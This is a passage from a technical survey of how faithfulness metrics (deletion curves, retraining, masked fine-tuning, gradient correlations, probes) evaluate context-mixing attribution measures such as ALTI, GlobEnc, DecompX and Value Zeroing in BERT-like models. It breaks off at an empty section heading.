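Deletion can rank the measures wrongly when removing some tokens does more damage than removing others. If the damage depended only on how many tokens are missing, it would affect every measure equally and leave their ranking intact. Suppose measure A picks words whose deletion lowers the probability by 0.30 through missing evidence and 0.05 through damage. Measure B picks punctuation and function words, whose deletion lowers it by 0.05 through missing evidence and 0.40 through damage. The experimenter sees only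 the total drops, 0.35 for A and 0.45 for B, so B appears better even though A found more of the evidence.

This problem has shown up in experiments. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) report in *F-Fidelity* that ordinary masking sometimes gave random explanations better scores than good ones. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) tested what RoBERTa, an encoder, does when every token is a mask. Only the length of the text is left, so a sensible model should do at least as well as one that always predicts the most common class. After ordinary fine-tuning, RoBERTa did worse than that, so it must have assigned some of these inputs a rarer class.

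A default answer of this kind distorts the deletion curves. If a sentiment model labels every heavily masked text negative, the curve drops steeply for positive reviews regardless of the order of deletion, and it hardly drops for negative ones.

### Removal, mask tokens and unknown tokens

Removing a token outright shifts every later token to a new position, so unchanged words get different positional embeddings. The remaining text can still be ordinary English, though, as when deleting "not" from "not good" leaves "good", which has the opposite meaning.

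Replacing a token instead of removing it keeps the other tokens in position but introduces a new token. BERT's pre-training includes mask tokens. According to Madsen and colleagues, however, masked language models usually train with only 12 or 15 per cent of tokens masked, while a deletion test goes up to 100 per cent. Fine-tuning on complete texts may also erase what the model learned about the mask token. The unknown-word token is even rarer in ordinary text, because BERT splits most unfamiliar words into pieces that are in its vocabulary.

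The context-mixing studies use all three methods: the ALTI paper removes tokens, the DecompX paper masks them, and the Value Zeroing paper replaces one word at a time with the unknown-word token.

Replacing a single word leaves most of the sentence intact, so damage to the input probably distorts blank-out scores less than it distorts deletion curves. The DecompX averages include every masking rate, and most of those rates are far above any used in pre-training.

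The choice between masking and removing words can also favour one method over another. In the ALTI study, Ferrando and colleagues computed integrated gradients along a path that starts from a row of mask tokens. Those scores therefore estimate the effect of masking words, but the test removed them. This mismatch may have put integrated gradients at a disadvantage. Edin and colleagues used the mask token both as the starting point for integrated gradients and to delete words in the test. DecompX still did best on their longer Yelp reviews, so its lead there doesn't depend on such a mismatch.

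### Retraining after removal

If the model has never seen damaged text, one remedy is to train a new model on damaged text. Hooker and colleagues proposed this for images in 2019 and called it ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). They score the features of every example, remove the top-scored ones from both the training and the test data, train a new model on what remains, and measure its accuracy. If accuracy drops more than it does after random removal, the removed features carried information that the new model could not get from the remaining features.

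When accuracy doesn't drop, the words the measure selected may be unimportant, or other words may repeat their information. Madsen and other co-authors published a recursive version in 2022 that addresses this by removing a few tokens at a time. After each step, it trains a new model and recomputes the scores on the reduced text, so a word that was redundant at first can move up the ranking once the words that repeat its information are gone.

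Both versions require many training runs. Comparing five measures at ten removal rates with five random seeds takes 250. Both also test whether a new model can do without the selected words, not whether the original model used them. The new model, trained without those words, may rely on substitutes that the original never used.

Retraining also leaks the label when the choice of deleted words depends on it. Suppose reviews contain both "great" and "dull", and a signed measure explains the correct label. Deleting the words it ranks highest removes "great" from positive reviews and "dull" from negative ones. The retrained model can then learn that a remaining "dull" means a positive review. Its accuracy stays high, so the measure looks unfaithful even though it identified the right words.

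The leak works the other way when the new model gets only the selected words, as in one of the tests in the DecompX paper. In that test, DecompX's selection beat ALTI's by 3.9 points on SST-2. DecompX's scores refer to one class, so its selection can keep "great" and drop "dull", which reveals the original model's prediction to the new model. ALTI's scores have no sign, so its selection would tend to keep both words. Part of the gap may come from this difference rather than from DecompX better identifying what the original model used.

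### Making masks familiar to the model

Madsen and colleagues avoid retraining by including masked texts in fine-tuning. They leave half the texts in each batch complete. For each text in the other half, they draw a masking rate between 0 and 100 per cent and mask that share of tokens at random. This trains the classifier on masks at every rate, so they can use the same classifier to make predictions and to test explanations.

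On 16 datasets, masked fine-tuning did not lower accuracy on complete texts. With every token masked, the models now did as well as always naming the most common class. The researchers also ran a statistical test that compares the model's internal vectors for a masked text with those for validation data. Only the models with masked fine-tuning passed it consistently. The test can detect unfamiliar input, but passing it doesn't prove that the input is familiar, and a few datasets failed it when every token was masked.

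The drawbacks are modest. Training takes roughly twice as many passes through the data, and some runs on artificial reasoning tasks are unstable. One model per dataset is enough to test any number of measures. The special training also meets the condition in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that training should cover the kind of altered input the test produces. However, a result for the specially trained model can't be assumed to hold for a classifier with ordinary fine-tuning, such as those in the ALTI and DecompX papers.

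To evaluate a measure, Madsen and colleagues mask the tokens it scores highest, recompute the scores on the masked text, and repeat. They take the area between the resulting accuracy curve and the curve for random masking. A negative value means the measure does worse than random masking. The values below are for RoBERTa-base, in per cent. Blank-out here uses the mask token. bAbI-2 is a set of artificial reasoning questions.

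| Score | SST-2 | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Blank-out, signed | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Blank-out, unsigned | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| Integrated gradients, unsigned | 13.7 | 29.1 |
| Gradient alone, L2 norm | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Gradient×input, unsigned | 7.1 | 27.3 |
| Gradient×input, signed | −3.7 | 19.7 |

The table includes no context-mixing measures, but it still bears on how people have tested them. Keeping the sign triples the blank-out result on SST-2 and more than doubles that of integrated gradients, which supports the suspicion that DecompX gains a good deal from its sign. But the sign helps only when it is right, and signed gradient×input does worse than random masking on SST-2. In a linear model, signed gradient×input would exactly equal the effect of removing a word, so this encoder is far from linear, and the gradient at the full text is a poor guide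 to that effect. The GlobEnc paper validated its measure against unsigned gradient×input, which has the weakest unsigned score in both columns.

Madsen and colleagues give results from the recursive retraining test for three of the unsigned gradient scores. On SST-2, this test and masked fine-tuning both rank integrated gradients first, the plain gradient second and gradient×input last. On bAbI-2, integrated gradients comes last under retraining but first under masked fine-tuning, although its lead under masked fine-tuning is within the margin of error. The two tests also use different models, so one can't tell whether the test or the model caused the reversal.

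### Searching for the best deletion order

Deletion has a more basic problem, even with familiar inputs. If a steep deletion curve marks a good explanation, one can search directly for the order for deleting words that makes the curve steepest, without using any theory. Zhou and Shah (2022) did this for RoBERTa on film-review sentences in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*.

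A sentence of 19 words, the average length in their data, has about $10^{17}$ possible orders, too many to try, so they used beam search, which builds the order one word at a time and keeps only the most promising candidates. The search optimized comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. They deleted words outright and averaged over every number of deleted words, so the values below aren't comparable with those in the ALTI paper. SHAP estimates Shapley values.

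| Order from | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 |
| Removing one word at a time | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| Gradient alone, L2 norm | 0.327 | 0.108 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 |

The search wins on both metrics, and keeping 100 candidates takes slightly less time than LIME.

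The search might win by exploiting quirks of the metric or the model, so Zhou and Shah tested for both. It again came first on a metric it had not optimized, the share of words that must be deleted before the predicted class flips, with 25.2 per cent against LIME's 28.1. They also added random noise to the rankings, because an order that relied on lucky combinations of words should do much worse when neighbours in the ranking swap places. The search's results worsened slightly faster than the others' on some metrics but stayed ahead. They concluded that overfitting is slight at most. Their noise test can't rule out that the search favours words whose deletion damages the text, because deleting those words in a slightly different order would still damage it. Madsen and colleagues repeated the search in their masking-aware RoBERTa, where such damage is much less likely to explain its advantage,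 and it scored 56.4 on SST-2 against 51.6 for signed blank-out.

Zhou and Shah conclude that a metric and a definition of importance are interchangeable. Every metric defines an explanation, the one that scores highest on it, and every explanation method defines a metric, closeness to its own output. This applies to the blank-out test of Value Zeroing, which correlates a measure with the effects of deleting one word at a time. Deletion itself gets a perfect score on any such test, so if importance meant those effects, Value Zeroing could improve on deletion only in speed.

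A deletion metric fails as a definition of context mixing. The beam search uses only the model's input texts and output probabilities, so it would produce the same order for two networks with the same outputs and completely different internal routes. That order scores as the most faithful explanation available, even though it contains no information about what each token's vector took in or from where.

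Comprehensiveness and sufficiency also use only the order of the scores, so contributions of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 get the same result as 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04. Rollout and ALTI produce shares that sum to one, but no deletion curve of this kind has tested whether those shares can be read as percentages.

The metric is still useful. A measure meant to explain a prediction is flawed if it misses the words that control that prediction, and a deletion curve can expose this flaw. Edin and colleagues use the search result as a ceiling for the curve in their normalized metric.

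### What the metrics can tell apart

The ALTI paper justifies its choice of metrics by a study of the metrics themselves. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, had noticed that different faithfulness metrics prefer different explanations, and wanted a way to compare them. They introduced diagnosticity, the share of cases in which a metric $F$ prefers a relatively faithful explanation $u$ to a random one $v$:

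$$D(F) = \frac{1}{|Z|} \sum_{(u,v) \in Z} \mathbf{1}\big[F(u) > F(v)\big] ,$$

where $Z$ is the set of pairs. A metric that guesses would get about 0.5. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency had higher diagnosticity than the other metrics in the study and needed fewer runs of the model.

That is a good reason to prefer them to the alternatives, but the test is easy to pass. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) describes it as counting non-random explanations as faithful and random ones as unfaithful. In Zhou and Shah's results, even the plain gradient beats a random order by 0.109 in comprehensiveness. A metric can score non-random explanations above random ones every time and still rank ALTI and DecompX in the wrong order. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) extends diagnosticity with deliberately edited models, but for explanations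 written in words rather than token scores.

Some metrics fail even the easy test. Zhou and Shah tried one that puts the words back from least to most important and checks whether the prediction rises steadily. The random order scored best.

Deletion metrics may also favour methods that themselves work by altering the input. Ferrando and colleagues cite Zaman and Belinkov, who found such a bias in 2022 and attributed it to noise from unnatural inputs. Zhou and Shah's table fits this claim, with LIME and SHAP well ahead of the gradient methods. But unnatural inputs can't be the whole explanation, because blank-out also did very well in the model that Madsen and colleagues had trained to handle masks. A simpler reason is that these methods are already based on how the model reacts to missing words, which is what the test measures.

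Whether that is a bias depends on what one wants to know. Observing masked inputs is a legitimate advantage when predicting the effect of masking. But it is irrelevant to describing how tokens mix inside the network, and it puts measures such as ALTI and DecompX, which are computed from a single run on the full text, at a disadvantage. LIME's apparent win over DecompX on SNLI is therefore weak evidence against DecompX as a description of the network. The ALTI and DecompX papers also left out methods that observe masked inputs, so the two measures won every comparison there without facing their strongest competitors.

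### Do corrected metrics change the rankings?

Edin and colleagues compared the rankings from plain and normalized AOPC using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when every pair is in the same order in both rankings and falls by 0.2 for each 10% of pairs whose order differs.

| Data | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
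| Yelp | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| SST-2 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.43 |
| IMDB | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| SNLI | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| AG-News | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.67 |

The correction barely changes the ranking of methods on Yelp and IMDB, while on SNLI about one pair in ten changes places. The ranking should be fairly stable, because for a single text and model the correction subtracts the same number from every method's score and divides by the same number, which preserves their order. It can change the ranking only through the average over texts, where it gives more weight to texts with a narrow range of possible scores. Suppose scores can run from 0.2 to 0.3 on one text and from 0.2 to 0.8 on another. Method A scores 0.30 and 0.50, averaging 0.40, and method B scores 0.25 and 0.58, averaging 0.415. After rescaling, A averages 0.75 and B averages 0.57, so A ranks higher.

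However, normalization doesn't fix the problem of unnatural inputs, because it uses the same masked texts. The search for the best order may even find the masks that do the most damage. Normalization is also slow for long texts, taking about ten minutes for an input of 512 tokens.

F-Fidelity addresses the damage. Zheng and colleagues fine-tune one copy of the model on randomly masked inputs and use it to test every measure. In the test, they mask a random subset of the top-scored tokens, never a larger share of the input than they masked in fine-tuning. The fine-tuning masks don't depend on any explanation, so they can't leak the label as ROAR's do. But the researchers are still testing an altered copy, not the original model.

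To check the metric, they replaced more and more of a reasonable explanation with noise, which gives a series whose correct order is known. With image classifiers, the measured order depended heavily on the metric. On one dataset, with explanations from Grad-CAM, a method for image models, ordinary masking put the series almost in reverse. Its correlation with the correct order was −0.81, compared with −0.99 for ROAR and 0.60 for F-Fidelity.

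The problem nearly disappeared on text. With an LSTM (an older kind of network that reads words in sequence) on SST-2 and a question-answering dataset, ordinary masking recovered the correct order almost perfectly, leaving little room for F-Fidelity to improve on it. This is mildly reassuring about deletion tests on sentences, but results from an LSTM may not hold for BERT. The test was also coarse, since each step in the series replaced another fifth of the explanation with noise. Many differences between context-mixing measures are much smaller than that, and a metric that passes this test could still get them wrong.

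## Do tests of the final prediction validate scores for a single layer?

Gradient×input and deletion curves can test a context-mixing measure's layer scores only after rollout has combined them into one score per token. For a 25-token sentence in BERT-base, which has twelve layers, rollout reduces 6,900 layer scores to 25. Most comparisons use only the order of those 25.

Very different layer scores can therefore lead to the same result. In the earlier two-layer example, token 2's rollout score of 0.48 at position 1 came from mixing in both layers. A measure that assigned no mixing to the first layer and 0.48 to the second would give the same final score.

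A bad result is just as hard to interpret. The layer scores may be wrong, or rollout may lose important information by reducing each contribution vector to a number. Even if both are sound, the measure may do badly on the test because it leaves out the classification head, which determines which parts of the final vector affect the prediction.

### How much the upper layers count

GlobEnc's results on SST-2 show how insensitive the whole-model test can be. Modarressi and colleagues computed the correlation with gradient×input after each layer. It was 0.74 when they stopped rollout after layer 6 and 0.77 when they continued to layer 12.

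Stopping after layer 6 gives the same result as multiplying by identity matrices for layers 7 to 12, which would mean that tokens take in nothing from each other in those layers. A measure that gave these scores would be wrong for six of the twelve layers, but its correlation of 0.74 would still be slightly higher than the 0.73 for norms with the measured residual, chained through all twelve layers.

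Modarressi and colleagues conclude from the flat curve that BERT identifies the decisive words in its first few layers and makes only minor adjustments afterwards. That may be true, but it also means a high correlation is hardly evidence for the scores in the upper layers.

### Two normalizations that offset each other

The norm-based score that includes the residual connection and only the first layer normalization is the clearest case of a layer score failing a whole-model test. Its correlation with gradient×input on SST-2 is −0.21. In every model and dataset that Modarressi and colleagues tried, the correlation drops for this score and recovers when the score also includes the second layer normalization.

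| Model and data | Neither normalization | First only | Both (GlobEnc) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, SST-2 | 0.73 | −0.21 | 0.77 |
| BERT-base, MNLI | 0.75 | −0.06 | 0.78 |
| BERT-base, HateXplain | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| BERT-large, SST-2 | 0.77 | −0.07 | 0.83 |
| BERT-large, MNLI | 0.66 | −0.35 | 0.77 |
| BERT-large, HateXplain | 0.73 | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| ELECTRA, SST-2 | 0.54 | −0.24 | 0.64 |
| ELECTRA, MNLI | 0.54 | −0.16 | 0.68 |
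| ELECTRA, HateXplain | 0.44 | −0.07 | 0.47 |

Each normalization multiplies the entries of a vector by learned factors. A few of these factors are outliers, at least three standard deviations from the mean. In BERT, the outliers of the two normalizations have a strong negative correlation, so one normalization tends to shrink the dimensions that the other stretches. As an explanation, Modarressi and colleagues speculate that the two effects partly cancel.

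Suppose two tokens have the contribution vectors (3, 0.2) and (1, 1), with lengths of about 3.0 and 1.4. If the first normalization multiplies the second dimension by 10, the vectors become (3, 2) and (1, 10), with lengths of about 3.6 and 10.0, so the second token now has the longer vector. If the second normalization multiplies that dimension by 0.1, the original vectors and their order return. A score computed between the two normalizations ranks the second token higher because of a dimension that the second normalization then shrinks.

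This explanation fits the correlations, but it is still a guess about their cause. Computing the length without the outlier dimensions would test it. If those dimensions are responsible, the score with only the first normalization should recover.

Even if the account is right, −0.21 doesn't show that the score describes the attention block badly. The contribution vectors add up exactly to the block's output, apart from a constant. The problem arises when rollout joins the layers, because it treats that output as the next layer's input, skipping the feed-forward network, residual connection and another normalization in between.

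*Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* supports the idea that neighbouring components offset each other. Kobayashi and colleagues computed a norm-based map of token contributions before and after each component, and measured the change as one minus the Spearman correlation between the two maps. On Wikipedia text, the average change across BERT-base's layers was 0.21 for the feed-forward network and 0.27 for the normalization after it. In GPT-2, the figures were 0.15 and 0.38. The residual connection and normalization around the feed-forward network tended to weaken its effect. Scores computed only partway through a layer can therefore differ noticeably from scores for the whole layer.

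To include the feed-forward network, they used integrated gradients to divide the output of its activation function $g$ among the tokens. If token $j$ contributes $x_j$ to a total $S$, and the path starts from zero, its share is

$$x_j \int_0^1 g'(tS)\,dt = x_j\,\frac{g(S)}{S} ,$$

as long as $g(0)=0$. This is the common slope that DecompX uses. Apart from biases, the two methods therefore divide the activation in the same way, so agreement between them on this step would not be independent evidence that the division is correct.

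ALTI also includes only the first normalization, yet it did very well in deletion tests, and Ferrando and colleagues found that adding the second barely changed its deletion curves. Its use of the Manhattan distance can partly explain this, because that distance gives less weight to very large entries. If all 768 entries of a vector have the same size and one grows thirtyfold, it makes up 54 per cent of the squared Euclidean length but only 4 per cent of the Manhattan length. However, ALTI also did well on BERT with the Euclidean distance, so its comparison with the layer's output probably matters too. Large entries that cancel between tokens make the tokens' vectors longer without bringing them closer to the output.

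GlobEnc's results come from correlations with gradients and ALTI's from deletion tests, but together they make it hard to infer from GlobEnc's correlations alone that every measure must cover both normalizations.

### Gradients between hidden states

Modarressi and colleagues also ran a check that uses neither rollout nor the classification head. Its reference score is the gradient of one layer's output vector with respect to that layer's input vectors, multiplied by the input:

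$$c^{\ell}_{i \leftarrow j} = \left\lVert \frac{\partial e_i^{\ell}}{\partial e_j^{\ell-1}} \odot e_j^{\ell-1} \right\rVert_F .$$

Here $e_j^{\ell-1}$ is the vector at position $j$ before layer $\ell$, and $e_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after it. The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The method adapts Hidden Token Attribution, which Brunner and colleagues proposed in 2020. Their version did not multiply by the input.

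The derivative for a single pair of tokens is a 768-by-768 table of numbers, so one layer requires about 370 million numbers for a 25-token sentence. Modarressi and colleagues therefore used only 256 SST-2 sentences. Calculating the derivatives for these took about two hours, compared with five seconds for all the context-mixing measures together.

For each layer, they computed the Pearson correlation between this reference and three norm-based maps. Pearson correlation uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. The map with only the first normalization agreed with the reference much less than the maps with neither or both. Since this check involves no rollout, rollout can't be the only reason for the poor whole-model result. But the reference covers the entire layer, while the score with one normalization describes only the attention block, so part of the mismatch arises because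 they measure different things.

This is the most direct layer-level evidence for GlobEnc, but the reference is again an unsigned gradient norm, and it includes changes in the attention weights, which contribution vectors hold fixed. The residual connection can also inflate the correlation, because it makes each token's score for itself much larger than its scores for other tokens. For example, if the diagonal entries in two 25-token maps exceeded the other entries by ten times the standard deviation of those other entries, the maps would have a Pearson correlation of about 0.79 even if all their other variation were unrelated.

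The large diagonal can't explain the whole pattern, because the score with one normalization also includes the residual and still does worse. Correlating only the off-diagonal scores, which are between different tokens, would show how well GlobEnc measures context mixing itself.

### Interventions inside the layers

A more recent study intervenes inside the layers instead of deleting input tokens. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, score how far each token's weighted value vector points in the direction of the attention output $o_i$:

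$$c_{ij} = \frac{\langle o_i,\ \alpha_{ij}\tilde{v}_j \rangle}{\lVert o_i \rVert^2} ,$$

where $\tilde{v}_j$ is the value vector after the output matrix and $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ is the dot product. The scores can be negative and sum to one over all tokens and heads. For the earlier invented vectors (3, 0), (1, 2) and (0, −2), this formula divides the credit 75, 25 and 0 per cent, whereas length divided it 41, 31 and 28, and ALTI gave everything to the first.

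Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested the scores on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In each head of each layer, they averaged a token's scores over the later positions that could attend to it, then set the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-scored tokens to zero. Contribution weights were better than attention weights, with or without value norms, at identifying the tokens whose removal mattered most and least.

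The design improves on earlier tests by avoiding rollout and intervening on the vectors that the scores describe. But the intervention affects every layer at once, and its effect is measured only at the model's output, as a change in perplexity (how badly the model predicts text) or task accuracy. Averaging over positions also removes the information about which token contributed to which, so a measure could still pass if it identified heavily used tokens but assigned their contributions to the wrong positions.

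One could validate the scores for one layer by zeroing value vectors in that layer alone and measuring the change in each position's output vector. But Value Zeroing defines its scores this way, so it would necessarily score best on this test.

### The same vectors with and without the head

DecompX lets us test the effect of the classification head without changing how context mixing is measured. In the version without the head, Modarressi and colleagues scored each token by the length of its contribution to the final CLS vector. In the full version, they passed the same contribution vectors through the head to get signed scores for the predicted class. The table shows AOPC after masking the highest-scored tokens, so higher is better.

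| Measure | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |
| DecompX without biases | 0.635 | 0.705 | 0.437 | 0.615 |
| DecompX without feed-forward networks | 0.494 | 0.601 | 0.452 | 0.546 |
| DecompX without the head | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |
| GlobEnc with feed-forward networks | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
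| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |

Without its classification head, DecompX's SST-2 score falls from 0.627 to 0.288, below both GlobEnc and ALTI. Even a random order got 0.245 in a separate run by Abbasi and colleagues, although the two runs aren't exactly comparable. The contribution vectors up to the last layer are identical with and without the head, so both versions would get the same score if AOPC measured how well these vectors describe context mixing.

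The head doesn't cause the entire drop. Removing it also removes the sign and the reference to a class, and Modarressi and colleagues switch to vector length at the same point. Applying ALTI's distance to the final contribution vectors would show how much of the drop comes from using length. On MNLI, where the drop is only 0.112, length evidently works much better than on SST-2.

The results without biases show another limit of the deletion test, which is that it doesn't favor scores that add up exactly to the logit. Leaving out the biases breaks this sum, but AOPC rises slightly on three of the four tasks. Modarressi and colleagues keep the biases mainly because they make the positive and negative scores easier to interpret, which is a sensible reason.

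Modarressi and colleagues also claim that carrying vectors through the layers works better than rollout. To test this, they compare DecompX without the head to a version of GlobEnc that includes the feed-forward networks. Both use vector lengths, but only GlobEnc reduces the vectors to numbers after every layer. The results support the claim on three of the four tasks, with DecompX ahead by 0.058 on MNLI, 0.026 on QNLI and 0.029 on HateXplain. On SST-2, it is behind by 0.038.

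This is moderate evidence that rollout loses useful information. The mathematical objection to rollout doesn't depend on this evidence. But avoiding the loss doesn't always improve the deletion score. For example, ALTI, which uses rollout, beats DecompX without the head on SST-2 and HateXplain. On those tasks, how a measure converts vectors into scores seems to matter at least as much as how it combines the layers.

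### Can probes provide a reference for each layer?

In *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, Mohebbi and colleagues tried a different layer-level reference, based on what each vector contains. For each layer, they trained a probe, a small separate classifier, on their number-agreement sentences to predict from the vector at the masked position whether the cue word was singular or plural. They reasoned that if a measure tracks mixing correctly, the probe should do better at layers where the measure gives more weight to the cue word.

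They measured the probe's success by compression. This is the number of bits needed to write down the labels without any help, divided by the number needed with the probe's predictions:

$$\text{compression} = \frac{N \log_2 K}{\text{MDL}} .$$

$N$ is the number of examples, $K$ is the number of classes (here two), and MDL is the minimum description length, which also counts the bits needed to learn the probe. A probe that guesses at random has a compression of 1. The fine-tuned model reached a compression of 2.45 at layer 9, so a thousand labels would take about 408 bits instead of 1,000.

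For each measure, the researchers then calculated the correlation across layers between compression and the cue word's share of the score. For GlobEnc and ALTI, they used the layer scores without rollout.

| Score | Pre-trained | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Norms | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Norms, with residual and first normalization | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Attention weights | 0.10 | 0.08 |
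| GlobEnc | −0.01 | −0.12 |
| ALTI | −0.01 | −0.12 |
| Norms, with residual | −0.35 | −0.24 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.86 | −0.77 |
| Gradient×input | −0.96 | −0.99 |
| DeepLIFT | −0.97 | −1.00 |

This ranking differs sharply from the deletion results on sentiment data, where ALTI did well and Value Zeroing did badly. The tasks also differ, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Still, ALTI's success after rollout doesn't guarantee that its scores for individual layers will do well in this test.

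Each correlation is computed over only twelve layers. With twelve unrelated pairs of values, a Spearman correlation beyond ±0.59 occurs about one time in twenty, so Value Zeroing's results are only just outside the range expected by chance. A rough 95 per cent interval around 0.65 runs from about 0.1 to 0.9, which includes the 0.52 for norms. Even this interval is too narrow, because neighbouring layers aren't independent. The fine-tuned model started from the pre-trained one, so the second column is not a fully separate replication.

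The more serious problem is that compression increases with depth. Mohebbi and colleagues report that it rises at every layer. If so, ranking the layers by compression is the same as numbering them from first to last. Spearman's correlation uses only ranks, so the test then measures whether the share on the cue word also grows with depth. Using the layer number itself as the score would give a perfect correlation of 1, even though it contains no information about any word.

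This also explains the extreme results for gradients. Mohebbi and colleagues computed the gradient of the correct answer with respect to the vectors at each layer, and found that the cue word's share was highest in the early layers. They conclude that gradient-based scores are unreliable for analysing individual layers.

Suppose the masked position takes in the cue's number at layer 4, and the model doesn't use the cue position again. Changing the vector at the cue position after layer 4 then has no effect on the answer, so its gradient should drop to zero, even though a probe can still recover the number from the masked position. One would expect a correlation near −1 from a score that correctly measures how much a position still influences the answer, which is different from the mixing in one layer. The gradients between hidden states that Modarressi and colleagues used don't have this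 problem.

A better comparison would use the change in compression from one layer to the next. The residual connection can keep the number available in the masked vector long after the layer that brought it in, so high compression at layer 11 doesn't imply any mixing there. In the fine-tuned model, compression jumps at layer 4, from 1.52 to 1.72, and at layer 9, from 2.03 to 2.45. Mohebbi and colleagues report that the cue word also gets more weight at these layers. That match is more informative than the 0.64, but it covers only two layers, and they reported it after looking at the results. Correlating all the changes would be a fairer test, though still a small one.

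Even a strong match would not show which position the information came from. If another token's representation already encoded the cue's number, the masked position could get it from there. The probe would then improve without any direct contribution from the cue position, and a correct layer score would give that position little weight.

### Does the residual connection dominate?

The layer-level tests don't resolve an important disagreement about how much context a token takes in at each layer. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the answer depends heavily on which components one includes. The table gives the average context-mixing ratio, the percentage that comes from other tokens.

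| Components included | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| Attention weights and value vectors | 85.2 | 84.4 |
| Attention weights, residual fixed at one half | 48.6 | 47.9 |
| Weights, value vectors and measured residual | 22.3 | 19.6 |
| The same, with the first normalization | 18.8 | 16.2 |

Attention draws mostly on other tokens, but its output is much shorter than the vector that the residual connection carries. Kobayashi and colleagues attribute this to the transformations inside BERT-base's attention, which shrink a typical vector to about 0.88 of its length, and to attention often giving its largest weights to tokens whose transformed vectors are short. The first normalization then reduces other tokens' share a little further.

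They point to other evidence that fits a low ratio, such as studies in which researchers removed many attention heads with little loss of performance. In the middle and upper layers, the ratio is also higher for masked tokens (19 to 30 per cent) than for tokens overall (15 to 20 per cent). This makes sense because the model must use context to fill in a mask.

A low ratio is compatible with Mohebbi and colleagues' reply that the residual connection already carries context from earlier layers. Suppose each layer takes 19 per cent from other positions and keeps 81 per cent, and that these shares multiply across layers, as they do in rollout. After twelve layers, only $0.81^{12}$, or about 8 per cent, has stayed at the same position throughout. The final vector can therefore consist mostly of context even though no layer mixes much. If each layer kept half, as rollout assumes, the share that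 never moved would be about 0.02 per cent.

The ratio also depends on how one adds up the other tokens' contributions. Kobayashi and colleagues take the length of their sum, which is smaller than the sum of their separate lengths unless they all point the same way. If a token's own contribution has length 10 and 24 other tokens each contribute a vector of length 1, at right angles to one another, the sum of those 24 vectors has length about 4.9 and the ratio is 33 per cent. But a norm-based matrix for rollout contains the separate lengths, which total 24, so 71 per cent of that token's row belongs to other tokens. A measured ratio of 19 per cent therefore doesn't mean that GlobEnc's matrices assign only 19 per cent to context.

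Value Zeroing leaves the residual intact, which avoids the dispute within a layer, but the dispute returns when rollout combines scores across layers. Suppose a position has the residual vector (10, 0, 0), and attention adds (0, 1, 0) from its own value and (0, 0, 1) from another token. If we ignore the rest of the layer, removing either value changes the output's direction by the same angle, so Value Zeroing gives each token one half once the scores are scaled to sum to one. A norm-based score that counts the residual as the position's own contribution would give 91 per cent to the position itself.

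An even split is correct for comparing the effects of the two value vectors, but rollout needs an estimate of how much of the vector stays in place, and an even split is far too low for that. This mismatch could partly explain Value Zeroing's poor deletion results on sentiment data. One could find out how much it contributes by adding the measured residual to Value Zeroing's matrices before multiplying them, then repeating the deletion test.

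## Is it circular to judge one attribution method by another?

Modarressi and colleagues argue that GlobEnc ranks tokens faithfully because its ranking correlates strongly with that of gradient×input, which they take to be faithful. To support that premise, they cite earlier researchers who had argued that gradients are a more robust basis for attribution than attention. They then report the correlation with gradient×input as their measure of faithfulness.

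The argument isn't strictly circular, since its conclusion is not among its premises. But it needs independent evidence that gradients are faithful, and that evidence comes largely from other contested tests. Ferrando and colleagues cite two studies, Atanasova and colleagues (2020) and Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in which gradient methods beat other methods on several faithfulness metrics. Such metrics often work by removing tokens, so the case for GlobEnc, which depends on gradients, also depends partly on deletion. The evidence for gradients also varies with the model. In the RoBERTa that Madsen and colleagues trained to handle masks, signed gradient×input did worse than random masking on SST-2.

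Even if gradients were fairly faithful, a high correlation with them wouldn't guarantee much. Suppose a correct ranking of the tokens exists. Let $a$ be the correlation between the new measure and the reference, and $b$ the correlation between the reference and the correct ranking. The new measure's correlation $c$ with the correct ranking can then be as low as

$$c_{\min} = ab - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)} .$$

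GlobEnc's average on SST-2 is $a = 0.77$. If $b$ is 0.9, $c$ is at least 0.41, but if $b$ is 0.6, $c$ could be slightly below zero.

The test also penalizes any measure that improves on gradients. With $b = 0.6$, a perfect measure would come last, with a correlation of 0.6 with gradient×input, behind GlobEnc at 0.77 and an exact copy of the gradient ranking at 1.

In *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, Mohebbi and colleagues object to using gradients as an "anchor of faithfulness" because gradient-based methods disagree considerably with one another. If so, a researcher who validates a measure against gradients has to choose which gradient-based method to trust.

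### How much attribution methods disagree

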